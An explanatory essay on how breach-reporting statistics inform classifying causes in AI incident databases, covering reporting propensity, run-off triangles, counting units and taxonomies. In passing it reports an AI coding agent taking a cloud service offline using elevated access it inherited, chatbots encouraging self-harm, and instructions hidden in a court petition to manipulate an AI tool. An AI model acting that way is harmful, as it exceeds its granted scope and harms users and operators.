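# What cyber breach reporting teaches about classifying causes in AI incident data

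## Breach records and AI incident records: what they are and how they are made

A data breach is an event in which data has demonstrably reached someone not authorised to have it. A thief who copies a customer file causes one, and so does a clerk who emails a patient list to the wrong address. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in harm, though some databases also count near misses. Public records of breaches go back about twenty years. AI incident records are newer. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018.

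People count breach records and AI incident records, sort them by cause and announce which causes are growing, such as stolen passwords in breaches or deepfake scams in AI incidents. Whether those claims are right depends a good deal on how the records were made.

### Breaches and notification laws

Until 2003, a US company that lost its customers' data could usually keep quiet about it. California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, which since July 2003 has required organisations to tell Californians whose data leaked. The other states followed, ending with Alabama and South Dakota in 2018, as Avanzi, Tan and colleagues describe in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023).

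A breach notice becomes a public record only if the organisation sends it to a state official as well as to the victims, and the official publishes it. The official is usually the attorney general (the state's chief law officer). States differ on both points. According to Avanzi and colleagues, 17 of 54 US states and territories did not require organisations to notify the attorney general in 2021, 14 required it for every breach, and 19 required it only above a threshold of 250, 500 or 1,000 affected residents. California has required it for breaches affecting more than 500 Californians since January 2012. By June 2023, authorities in 17 states were publishing lists of breaches.

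Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must report breaches of health data to the US Department of Health and Human Services, whose online portal lists those that affected 500 people or more. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, compiles a chronology of US breaches from the attorneys general, the news and company websites. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, keeps its own tally and publishes yearly totals. Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), which rests largely on case data from its own investigators and partner organisations. Verizon's analysts code each case in VERIS, a vocabulary for who acted, what they did, which asset was affected and how.

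Some of these collections draw on others. The Clearinghouse includes the attorneys general's lists, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Avanzi and colleagues prefer the state lists for counting breaches because a statute defines what belongs in them, whereas the researchers could not determine the Clearinghouse's exact collection standards. They also find the state lists more detailed than the Clearinghouse's chronology, although a commercial collection such as Advisen's Cyber Loss Data holds more about each event.

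### The AI collections

AI incident databases have no comparable legal notices to draw on, so they rely mostly on news reports. The EU and California require some companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules are narrow and that nobody has to make the reports public.

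AIID relies on people at both ends. Contributors submit articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors. Each submitted document is a "report", and the editors' own summary of the event is the "incident", so one incident can carry many reports. On 17 June 2026 AIID held 1,505 incidents, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. Editors added 148 new incident numbers between May and July, about fifty a month, and had reached number 1618 by the end of July, as Atherton reports in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). (The numbers are labels and can run ahead of the true count, since editors retire duplicates.)

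The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is almost entirely automatic. A news service groups articles by event and passes on the events that relate to AI, roughly a thousand a day. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, some 700 more than in mid-November. When Mengesha and colleagues separated the two earlier in the year, 5,312 of 14,530 entries were hazards.

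AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest repository. Anyone can propose a case through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it. Because the repository includes controversies, a public dispute over an opaque algorithm can qualify. Wang and colleagues found 2,249 records there in June 2026. They also compared a small sample of cases with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from AIID. Only six events appeared in both, although the databases have overlapping aims and could draw on the same world news.

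The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID. Language models read the AIID reports and classify each incident under five taxonomies (fixed sets of categories with rules for assigning incidents to them), which cover matters such as the severity and cause of the harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the method and a small test of it. Because the tracker relies on AIID's records, it also lacks any incidents AIID missed, and its charts cannot independently support AIID's charts.

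The databases differ in how they classify events that could have caused harm but didn't. AIID counts near-harm as an incident, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). A robot's dangerous movement is near-harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. AIAAIC's definition covers any event that "causes or potentially causes harm", as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm.

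A hazard in this sense is a much broader category than a near miss. The OECD monitor's hazards for early December 2026 included a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic AI risks. The monitor's labels also don't always match the OECD's definitions. In the same week, its language models classified a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident. The scam used AI-generated photographs, but bank staff and police stepped in before the target lost any money. It looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, and AIID's editors would call it near-harm.

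Such choices can change a collection's size severalfold. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf. It includes researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do, labelled as such, which AIID's editors normally exclude. Only 184 of the 487 records involve harm to a real party.

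### From event to trend

Every published claim about the causes of breaches or AI incidents comes from the same series of steps, and something can go wrong at each one.

1. An event happens. It may have no clean edges: a run of fake election videos can be one campaign or thirty separate acts.
2. Someone detects it and recognises it for what it is. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may do harm for years without anyone tracing the harm to the model.
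3. Someone reports it to a regulator, a journalist or a database. The organisation that knows most may have good legal reasons to stay silent.
4. An editor or a program enters it, either as a new record or as part of an old one. The OECD's pipeline gathers articles on an event for four days, so a follow-up story in the second week can turn into a second incident.
5. A coder, the person or language model that reads the report, assigns it to categories. Two coders may choose different causes, and the report may not give a cause at all.
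6. An analyst counts the records for a period. The count may follow the editors' working habits: in mid-2026 AIID gained a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton had gone looking for older local coverage there.
7. Someone publishes a trend. Readers may then take a rise in records for a rise in events.

Mengesha and colleagues picture the road into a database as a funnel in which the losses multiply. Suppose people detect half of all events, report half of those, and half of the reports make it into the database. The database then holds one event in eight. (These fractions are invented; nobody knows the real ones.)

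The public sees the last step, the reported trends. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote from AIID data that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024. Late in 2026 the OECD monitor's front page carried a note that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had gone down as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, but neither establishes whether AI systems had become more dangerous to use, because a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use the systems and how often a given amount of use does harm. Breach researchers face the same problem. Avanzi and colleagues cite rigorous studies of breach frequency that reach conflicting conclusions, and they suspect that differences in data collection explain at least part of the conflict.

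### Failure, misuse, attack and contributing factor

Step five is where causes enter the record, and four terms carry most of the weight there.

A failure is an incident in which an AI system did something its developer or operator did not intend, while nobody was using or attacking it to cause harm. For example, in April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway.

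Misuse is an incident in which a person deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. In May 2026, for example, scammers reportedly cloned a young woman's voice to convince a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area that her daughter had been kidnapped.

In an attack on an AI system, someone manipulates or breaks into the system itself. The same month, someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool the court used. All three cases come from Atherton's list.

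A contributing factor is a condition that made an incident possible, more likely or worse, whether or not it started the incident. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The outage was a failure, and the elevated access the agent had inherited from an engineer was a contributing factor.

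The first three terms describe the type of event, and any of these events can have a contributing factor. For example, an attacker can talk a customer-support chatbot into handing over an account only if the operator has given the chatbot power over accounts. If a database has a single field for "cause", the coder must choose between the manipulation and the permission. Atherton and McGregor avoid this problem, at least in principle, because they treat misuse, failure and security as lenses, and an editor may apply more than one to the same incident.

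The VERIS category "Misuse" means the abuse of access or privileges that a person was given, as when a nurse reads a celebrity's file. It does not refer to using an AI system as a weapon.

### Where the comparison is weak

Breach data is useful here because people have argued over it for so long. But breaches are in some ways the easier case.

A breach has a fairly clear legal definition. States disagree about which data count as personal and how many residents a breach must affect, but a lawyer can tell from the statute whether it covers a given leak. AI incidents had no consensus definition as of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed the line between a realised incident and a near miss among the open problems. They add that the EU, California and New York laws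 define only narrower categories of serious event and leave the general term undefined.

A breach also usually has an organisation at its centre. The hospital or company that held the data must send the notice, and it is a natural unit for counting, so the state lists treat each affected business as a separate event. The voice-cloning scam has no clear equivalent. The tool may have done exactly what the company built it to do, the person who used it is a criminal, and the victim is a mother who received a phone call. None of them has a breach-style duty to notify a public registry. AIID's editors keep separate fields for the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, and the harmed party can be something as abstract as "epistemic integrity".

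Even the AI's role in an incident can be uncertain. Classifying a breach depends mainly on whether the data got out, but an AIID editor has to judge whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which nobody can observe. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed an exposure of data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts on Claude, Anthropic's AI service, after an outside security firm had exploited a flaw in third-party software. This is easy to classify as a data breach. The monitor's language models also classed it as an AI incident because the accounts belonged to an AI service. Atherton and McGregor exclude leaks in which no AI component caused the exposure, so AIID's editors would probably leave it out.

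The comparison between cyber breaches and AI incidents fits attacks on AI systems best. Governments already have routines for sharing data about security flaws, and McGregor advises them to start their AI reporting there. He is less hopeful about reporting on harm in general, because a company that writes an honest, detailed account of how its product hurt someone creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against it.

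## Which incidents reach a database and what counts as one

Nobody knows what fraction of AI incidents ends up in a database, but the records can still show a trend if that fraction stays constant. If one event in eight is recorded both this year and next year, twice as many records means twice as many events. If the fraction changes, the trend in records can differ from the trend in events.

Avanzi and colleagues define the reporting propensity as the number of incidents reported in a period divided by the number that happened. If N incidents happen and people report a fraction p of them, the database receives R = p × N records. An analyst sees only R, so when it rises, they cannot tell from the total alone whether p rose, N rose or both did.

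Claims about causes are even more vulnerable to this problem, because incidents with different causes can be reported at different rates. In an invented example, 100 failures and 100 cases of misuse happen in each of two years. People report 10% of the failures in both years. They report 20% of the misuse in the first year and 40% in the second, after a run of press stories about deepfakes.

| | Year 1: real events | Year 1: records | Year 2: real events | Year 2: records |
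|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Misuse | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Misuse as a share | 50% | 67% | 50% | 80% |

The database has grown by two-thirds, misuse records have doubled, and misuse has risen from 67% to 80% of the total. An analyst could publish any of these changes as a real trend, even though nothing in the world has changed. The first year's share was already wrong, because misuse made up only half of the real events.

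Shares have one advantage over counts. The ratio of misuse records to failure records equals the real ratio multiplied by the ratio of the propensities to record misuse and failures. If newspapers start covering every kind of AI incident twice as much, both propensities and both counts double, but the shares stay the same. So a change in shares can be trustworthy even when neither propensity is constant, as long as both change by the same factor. Often they don't, because a new law, for instance, usually covers only some kinds of event.

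### Holding the law constant

The law strongly affects how likely organisations are to report a breach, because they seldom volunteer bad news. When Australia made breach notification mandatory, its regulator received about eight times as many notifications as in the previous year under a voluntary scheme (an increase of 712%), according to the regulator's figures, which Avanzi and colleagues cite. If the real number of breaches stayed the same, organisations had reported at most 12% of them under the voluntary scheme, and a smaller share if some breaches still went unreported under the mandatory one.

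A series of smaller changes of this kind affected the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's chronology of US breaches. California's attorney general, who supplied almost 10% of its entries, began to receive mandatory notices in 2012, and Washington's did in July 2015. Each new duty could raise the national total without any change in the number of breaches. Avanzi and colleagues had other reasons to abandon the chronology. It lacked the date on which each breach occurred, held few breaches reported after 2018, and showed a fall in breaches outside medicine after 2012, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of online commerce.

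Reporting thresholds also distort the data. Indiana requires notice of every breach that affects its residents, and only 7% of the breaches it publishes affect more than 500 of them. Washington requires notice only when a breach affects more than 500 residents, and 90% of the breaches it publishes do. Pooling the two lists therefore mixes mostly small breaches with mostly large ones. The causes probably differ too. A misaddressed letter exposes a handful of people, while a stolen database may expose thousands, so a high threshold should screen out more errors than thefts. Avanzi and colleagues don't test this, and most of the state lists have no field for the cause.

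They turned instead to the lists of eight states that publish both the date of a breach and the date of the notice: California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. They split the breaches into 15 groups by state and number of residents affected, and compared only groups that fell under similar definitions. They also excluded any period that the records did not fully cover. North Dakota has required notification since April 2015, for example, but every breach on its list was reported to the state after the start of 2019, so their North Dakota series begins in 2019.

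That left the reporting delay, the time between an incident and its appearance in the data. Recent periods always look quiet, because many of their breaches haven't come in yet. Insurers have the same problem with claims, and Avanzi and colleagues borrowed the insurers' tool, the run-off triangle. Each row holds the breaches that occurred in one quarter, and each column shows how many quarters later the reports arrived. Here is an invented example, seen from the end of the third quarter:

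| Breaches that occurred in | Reported in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Quarter 2 | 20 | 50 | not yet known | 70 |
| Quarter 3 | 20 | not yet known | not yet known | 20 |

If reports keep arriving in the usual pattern, breaches have held steady at 100 a quarter, even though the last column falls from 100 to 20. The first row shows that pattern, with 20% of reports arriving at once, 50% a quarter later and 30% after that. The 70 reports for the second quarter would then be 70% of an eventual 100, and the 20 for the third quarter would be 20% of an eventual 100.

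In the basic version of the statistical model, the expected number of reports in row i and column j is α_i × β_j, where α_i reflects how many breaches occurred in that quarter and β_j reflects how reports usually spread over time. β_j is the same for every row, so the model gives wrong estimates when reporting speed changes. If organisations become slower to report, and only 10 of the third quarter's 100 breaches are reported at once, the model still applies the old pattern and estimates 50 breaches. The analyst then wrongly concludes that breaches fell. Avanzi and colleagues therefore let the reporting pattern change over the years.

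The average reporting delay for breaches affecting more than 500 Californians grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 in late 2021. For small breaches in Indiana, it was 2.2 quarters until 2017 and reached 2.9 by mid-2021. Delays also lengthened in Maine, while Montana's average shortened slightly. In every state studied, the share of reports that arrived in the same quarter as the breach fell, from an average of more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021.

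With the missing reports filled in, the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and higher afterwards, whereas the raw counts would have shown a decline after 2020. Large breaches in California and small ones in Indiana jumped in the first quarter of 2020 and kept climbing. In most other groups, the number jumped and then levelled off. The data covers little of the period after the jump, since no series runs past 2021 and Maine's stops in mid-2020.

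Avanzi and colleagues' analysis is careful, but it has to assume that the fraction of breaches never reported stayed about the same. The triangle recovers only breaches that organisations will eventually report, so a change in that fraction could produce a false trend. The best evidence for the assumption is that the legal duty to report stayed about the same, but tougher penalties, for example, could have made organisations more likely to report without any change in the definition of a reportable breach. The data from the eight states also aren't independent, because a single breach at a national company can appear on all their lists, and the researchers don't know how much of the similarity between states comes from such shared breaches. They also can't say whether organisations had become slower to discover breaches or slower to report them, because only Maine publishes discovery dates.

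### When the contributors change

Verizon's DBIR has no statute to keep its intake steady, and the partner organisations that supply its cases come and go.

Errors, such as emailing a file to the wrong person, played a part in 28% of the breaches covered by Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2024). The report links the growth in errors to several new contributors that receive breach notices under mandatory reporting laws. The analysts felt that this confirmed an old suspicion that errors are more common than one would guess from the news or from the cases that security investigators handle. That seems plausible, because companies call in investigators after a ransomware attack but rarely over a misaddressed letter, though the law may require them to report both.

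The 28% covers every breach in which an error played any part. For comparing editions there is a narrower measure, the group of cases that Verizon's analysts label "Miscellaneous Errors", and its share in 2024 was 25%. These are the figures for three editions:

| Edition | Error breaches | All breaches | Share | Change in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,671 | 10,626 | 25% | New contributors that receive mandatory notices |
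| 2025 | 1,449 | 12,195 | 12% | A different mix of contributors |
| 2026 | 1,750 | 22,624 | 8% | More contributors, and bulk data on extortion and espionage campaigns |

Errors' share of breaches fell by two-thirds in two years, but the counts don't show that organisations cut their errors by that much. The number of error breaches fell by almost half between the 2024 and 2025 editions, which Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) attributes to a probable change in the contributors and "not a miraculous lack of people making mistakes". The number then rose by 21% while the share kept falling.

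The share of errors fell the second time because the total number of breaches grew. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), its analysts had expanded their contributor base and become better at collecting data in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and ransomware groups. Breaches other than errors nearly doubled, from 10,746 to 20,874. Had they stayed at the 2025 level, the same 1,750 errors would have made up 14% of breaches, and the share would have risen. The bulk data don't explain the whole decline since 2024, however, because the share had already dropped from 25% to 12% before those data came in.

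The new sources also changed who appeared to make the errors. In the 2024 edition, ordinary users accounted for 87% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, while system administrators fell from 46% to 11%. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) attributes most of the administrators' decline to the surge in misdelivery, an error anyone with an email account can make. A security manager who looked only at the percentages might have concluded that administrators had become more careful and moved the training budget elsewhere.

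Reporting duties can inflate a sector's incident count in the same way. Public administration had the most incidents in the 2024 edition, partly because of new mandatory reporting measures, according to ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised*. Verizon counts incidents even when no leak is confirmed. The sector's incidents fell from 12,217 in that edition to 1,422 in the next, while its confirmed breaches fell only from 1,085 to 946.

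The margins of error don't reflect any of this. Verizon's *Appendices* (2024) report a random sampling error for breaches of at most 0.8 percentage points that year, but the error share then moved by 13 points when the contributors changed. A margin of error measures random variation in sampling from a given source, not the effect of switching to another source. Verizon's analysts acknowledge that their data is a convenience sample and that a few contributors supply a large part of it, and they make no claim that it represents all breaches.

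The chance that an incident reaches a database can change even when the contributors stay the same, because someone has to find the incident first. Verizon reported that misconfiguration, such as leaving a database open to the internet, had been declining among errors for three years. Safer default settings may be the reason, but Verizon's analysts also suggest that security researchers, who find many of these open databases, were spending less time looking for them.

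### One event or many

In 2017 someone breached a hotel reservation system run by Sabre, a travel technology company, and exposed data belonging to the businesses that used it. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded one event, under Sabre's name, while the state lists recorded many, because each affected business had its own legal duty to report. Avanzi and colleagues, who use this example, prefer to count each business's report separately because they are writing for insurers, and an insurer that covers both Sabre and its clients may have to pay each of them.

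Counting Sabre once is right for measuring how often attackers get into reservation systems, while counting each affected hotel is right for estimating how likely a hotel is to suffer a breach. The two methods can produce different trends from the same events. As more companies rely on the same few suppliers, each break-in reaches more of them, and a count of affected businesses will rise even if the number of break-ins does not. This matters in current data, since Verizon's 2026 report found a third party involved in 48% of breaches, a 60% increase on the year before.

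Whether a database counts victims or campaigns also affects its breakdown of causes. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file transfer program, and stole data from a great many organisations. In the DBIR's education data for that year, 56% of breaches involved the exploitation of a software flaw, and ransomware's share shrank. Verizon attributes both to MOVEit. This one campaign changed the mix of causes for a whole sector because each victim was counted separately, whereas it would have been one record among hundreds if campaigns had been counted instead.

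Merging duplicates is a separate task, meant to count each event once under whichever definition the analyst has chosen. State officials sometimes enter a follow-up notice as a new breach, so Avanzi and colleagues moved the new information into the original record and deleted the extra entry.

AI incidents are harder to count than breaches because there is often no breached organisation to use as the unit. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to forty people, that could be one incident (the model's flaw), forty (one for each person) or some number in between (the cases that reached a newspaper). AIID partly addresses this with "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes as events that share similar causes, harms and system characteristics with an incident already in the database. The incident count rises only if editors give the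 second case its own incident number instead of filing it as a variant of the first.

The number of incidents in a database depends heavily on whether editors recognise when a new report describes an incident already listed. In the data that Russo and colleagues used, 815 incidents had 3,805 reports, almost five each, and editors had linked every report to its incident by hand. An editor who misses a link counts the same incident twice, while linking too freely can hide a separate incident inside an existing one. Russo and colleagues built a program that ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. It worked much better with the full description than with the title alone. A tool like this can suggest likely matches, but someone still has to decide whether two similar events are the same event.

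Mengesha and colleagues ran into the unit problem when they searched two databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Their results for 2024 and 2025 depend almost entirely on what one counts:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Instances of harm described in those AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
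| Matching OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD monitor, after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Both AIID entries from 2024 describe one person's suicide. The 12 from 2025 are six individual cases, three safety tests and three broad accounts of a pattern. Two of the broad accounts produce nearly all of the very large total. One of those two is based on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD monitor, most of the 77 entries are duplicates, lawsuits over the same deaths or general stories about chatbots. Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or by a factor of thousands.

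Deepfake campaigns pose the same problem for misuse. Suppose that in one year a group posts 30 fake videos of a candidate and a faulty chatbot misleads 30 customers. Misuse makes up half the records if an editor counts every video and every customer separately, or if the editor counts one campaign and one flaw. But if the editor counts the videos as one campaign and the customers as 30 incidents, misuse falls to 3% of the records, and if the editor does the reverse, it rises to 97%. The example is extreme, but an editor could plausibly group only the videos, because newspapers tend to cover a disinformation campaign as a single story and injured customers one at a time. AIID's editors sometimes group closely related events under one title when the coverage treats them as one story.

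### What reaches an AI incident database

Public AI databases depend on the news, so they are skewed toward the kinds of incidents it covers. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to catch harm that is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly connected to AI, especially if the victim speaks English and is willing to talk. A chatbot that says something shocking and goes viral will be recorded. Bias cases that victims pursue through the courts have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet. Slow harm spread thinly over many people has little chance.

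These preferences could make misuse look either more or less common, relative to failure, than it is. A deepfake of a politician obviously involves AI, whereas a benefits system that wrongly rejects a few applicants each week may look like ordinary bureaucracy, which would inflate the recorded share of misuse. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not disclose what they do and that failed attacks go unreported. A fraud victim may also never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. These gaps would lower the share, and I would not trust anyone's guess about the net effect.

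For trends, the size of the bias matters less than whether it stays constant. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons between two periods are more reliable than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out. Avanzi and colleagues make the same assumption about state breach lists, but there a statute keeps the intake steady. What enters an AI database depends on the habits of journalists, volunteers and editors, and there are good reasons to expect these to change.

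Since 123 named people sent in most of AIID's submissions, one busy contributor joining or leaving could shift the mix of incidents. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, but some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages with machine translation. A volunteer who creates an alert for "deepfake" makes deepfake incidents more likely to be submitted without changing the likelihood for faulty scoring systems, much as in the invented example where misuse doubles from 20 records to 40.

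The editors' time also limits how many incidents AIID records. If its editors can process only about fifty incidents a month, their recent rate, and sixty eligible ones arrive, the yearly count reflects the editors' capacity and will stay flat even if the number of incidents doubles. Each category's share of incidents then depends on which cases the editors take first. An automatic system such as the OECD's monitor avoids this limit but still depends on news coverage.

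Delay probably differs by cause as well. A viral fake video can enter a database within days, while evidence of a biased algorithm may take years of litigation to emerge. If so, the most recent year will always over-represent incidents that are recorded quickly, and comparing it with older, more complete years will make misuse appear to be rising even when it isn't. A run-off triangle for each cause could correct this if the records gave both the date of the event and the date of entry, and if editors' searches for old cases did not distort the pattern of delays.

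The largest jump in reported incidents may come when companies begin to report under legal duties. Australia's eightfold increase shows how large such a jump can be, and the 2024 DBIR shows how it can change the mix of causes. Companies would mostly report failures in their own systems, and they would know much less about a stranger's voice-cloning scam. Failures should therefore make up a larger share of reported incidents, as errors did in Verizon's data. This change would appear in the public databases only if the authorities published the reports, which current laws don't require.

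### Why overlap cannot reveal the missing incidents

One could try to estimate how many incidents two databases both miss from how much they overlap. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. For example, they net 20 fish, mark them and put them back, then net 16 and find that six are marked. If the same share of all the fish in the pond are marked, the pond holds about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6).

These figures come from Wang and colleagues' small sample of AIAAIC and AIID cases with "agent" in the title. The two lists contain 30 different incidents, so the capture-recapture formula used to count fish implies that about 23 more are missing from both databases. Wang and colleagues rightly don't draw this conclusion.

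The formula assumes that the two databases collect incidents independently. AIAAIC and AIID both depend on the news, so a famous incident is likely to appear in both and an obscure one in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing incidents too small. Other problems make the overlap too small and the estimate too large. AIAAIC accepts controversies that AIID's editors would reject, and two editors may title the same event differently, so that only one title contains the word "agent". Since the errors run in both directions, 53 isn't a safe minimum. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap, and would be 64 with five shared incidents instead of six.

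A second overlap figure in the same study shows how unstable the method is here. In a broader search for incidents involving AI agents, Wang and colleagues retrieved 979 records from the two databases and removed 29 duplicates, which left 641 from AIAAIC and 309 from AIID. The fish formula then gives a total of between 7,100 and 7,500 incidents, depending on which database the duplicates were removed from. The databases held more than half of all agent incidents by the first calculation, but about 13% by this one. The search may explain part of the gap. The researchers built their list of agent products from AIAAIC's records, so an incident in both databases may have come up in only one.

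Wang and colleagues had a sound way to estimate how many relevant incidents their search had missed inside the two databases. They drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records the search had left out and found that 23 were relevant, which suggests roughly 230 missed incidents in all. They could do this because they had a complete list of the records to sample from. No such list exists for events that never reached a database, and the overlap between two collections built from press coverage can't be used to estimate how many events had no chance of being covered.

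### Flagging how a record got in

Some selection effects are easy to handle if someone records them. Verizon records how cases were selected in the VERIS Community Database, a free public collection of disclosed security incidents coded in VERIS. Its staff choose most cases at random from a pool of candidates, with a preference for recent ones, but they deliberately add healthcare cases and some priority cases. The field "plus.sub_source" marks these additions as "phidbr" for healthcare and "priority" for the others.

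Verizon also published the make-up of the pool for each year, as it stood in January 2018. None of the 1,199 candidates for 2013 were labelled as healthcare, compared with 516 of the 1,996 for 2016. An analyst can use these figures to correct for the deliberate selection by weighting the records. If healthcare cases made up 26% of a year's pool but half of the coded records, each healthcare record would count as about half a case (26 ÷ 50) and every other record as about one and a half (74 ÷ 50). The selection affects the data on causes because errors have been among the three most common types of healthcare breach for as long as Verizon has tracked them, so extra healthcare records add extra errors.

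The weights correct only for how cases were selected from the pool, not for how incidents entered it. Even so, a similar flag on AIID's cluster of older incidents from Kosovo would let an analyst leave them out of a yearly trend and still use them to study what happened there.

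## How breach databases classify causes

A coder picks each breach's cause from a list, and the categories on that list limit what the statistics can show. If a thief takes a laptop from a hospital employee's car, the US health department files the breach under theft, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse files it under portable devices. Both labels are accurate, but the Clearinghouse's category also includes lost laptops, so it can't be used to count thefts.

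### Tests for a good taxonomy

Security researchers were arguing about lists of causes before any breach notification law existed. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr et al., 1994) classifies software flaws separately by how they got in, when they got in, and where in the system they sit. Under "how", it divides flaws into intentional and inadvertent, then divides the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. A flaw is intentional but non-malicious if, for example, a programmer deliberately adds a feature that creates a vulnerability but means no harm.

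*An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1997) classified events rather than flaws. It covered 4,299 incidents from the files of the CERT Coordination Center, which handled reports of internet security problems, and described an attack as a path from the attacker, through tools and access, to results and objectives. Howard also listed tests for a good taxonomy, four of which apply directly to cause data. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that an incident fits only one, and exhaustive, so that every incident fits somewhere. Definitions should be unambiguous, and results should be repeatable, so that different coders reach the same answer.

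In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Bishop and Bailey showed how hard it is to make categories exclusive. One of their examples was a flaw that the 1988 internet worm exploited in fingerd, a small network program. The flaw can be described as the program failing to check the length of its input, or as the operating system allowing data to run as instructions. Two people classifying the flaw carefully can therefore put it in different categories without either making a mistake.

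Breaches have the same problem. A thief, a careless employee and a missing password can all belong to one event.

### One label per breach

The simplest breach lists ignore this and give each breach a single label. These are the types in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Chronology FAQ*:

| Label | What it covers | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| HACK | Attacks from outside, such as ransomware and network intrusions | The method and where the attacker stood |
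| CARD | Skimming devices and tampered payment terminals | The method |
| INSD | Threats from authorised users | Who acted |
| PHYS | Loss or theft of paper documents | What held the data |
| PORT | Breaches of laptops, phones and tablets | What held the data |
| STAT | Breaches of desktop computers and servers | What held the data |
| DISC | Misconfigurations and other accidental disclosures | Whether anyone meant it |

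The labels describe different aspects of a breach, such as who was responsible and what held the data, so they can overlap. An employee who steals a company laptop fits both INSD and PORT. The labels also don't separate accidents from attacks. An older legend on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breaches* page defines both the paper and portable-device categories as items "lost, discarded or stolen", so an analyst who counts every PORT breach as accidental will include thefts.

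The seven categories on the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Data Breaches* page separate theft from loss, grouping lost items with employee error, negligence and improper disposal. But "Insider Theft" and "Physical Theft" overlap when an insider takes a laptop, and "Data on the Move" describes where the data was rather than what happened to it. The Center has fixed a similar problem by recording a subcontractor's involvement alongside the method of breach, instead of as a method itself. A subcontractor can suffer a hack, a theft or a mistake, so knowing that one was involved doesn't explain how the data got out.

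In *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors* (2026), the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse announced a separate field for the supplier where a breach began and a second layer of 36 specific methods beneath the old labels. HACK now includes methods such as ransomware, phishing and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on other sites). This helps, but phishing and ransomware are often two stages of the same attack, so a coder who has to choose one still leaves out the other.

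The US health department's Office for Civil Rights runs a breach portal that avoids some of the confusion by recording the type of breach and the location of the data separately. Its *HHS OCR Breach Report* form has a field for each, so a stolen laptop is entered as "Theft" and "Laptop". The form offers five types of breach: hacking or IT incident, improper disposal, loss, theft, and unauthorized access or disclosure.

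The last of these, unauthorized access or disclosure, is a residual category. *HHS Breach Reports Analysis* (2017), a questionnaire that researchers used to code the portal's breaches, defines it as applying only when no other category does, and gives a misdirected mailing as the example. The category also includes an employee who looks up a neighbour's records out of curiosity and one who looks up patients' records and sells them, since neither has broken into a system or stolen equipment. Having a residual category makes the list exhaustive, but it groups innocent mistakes with crimes.

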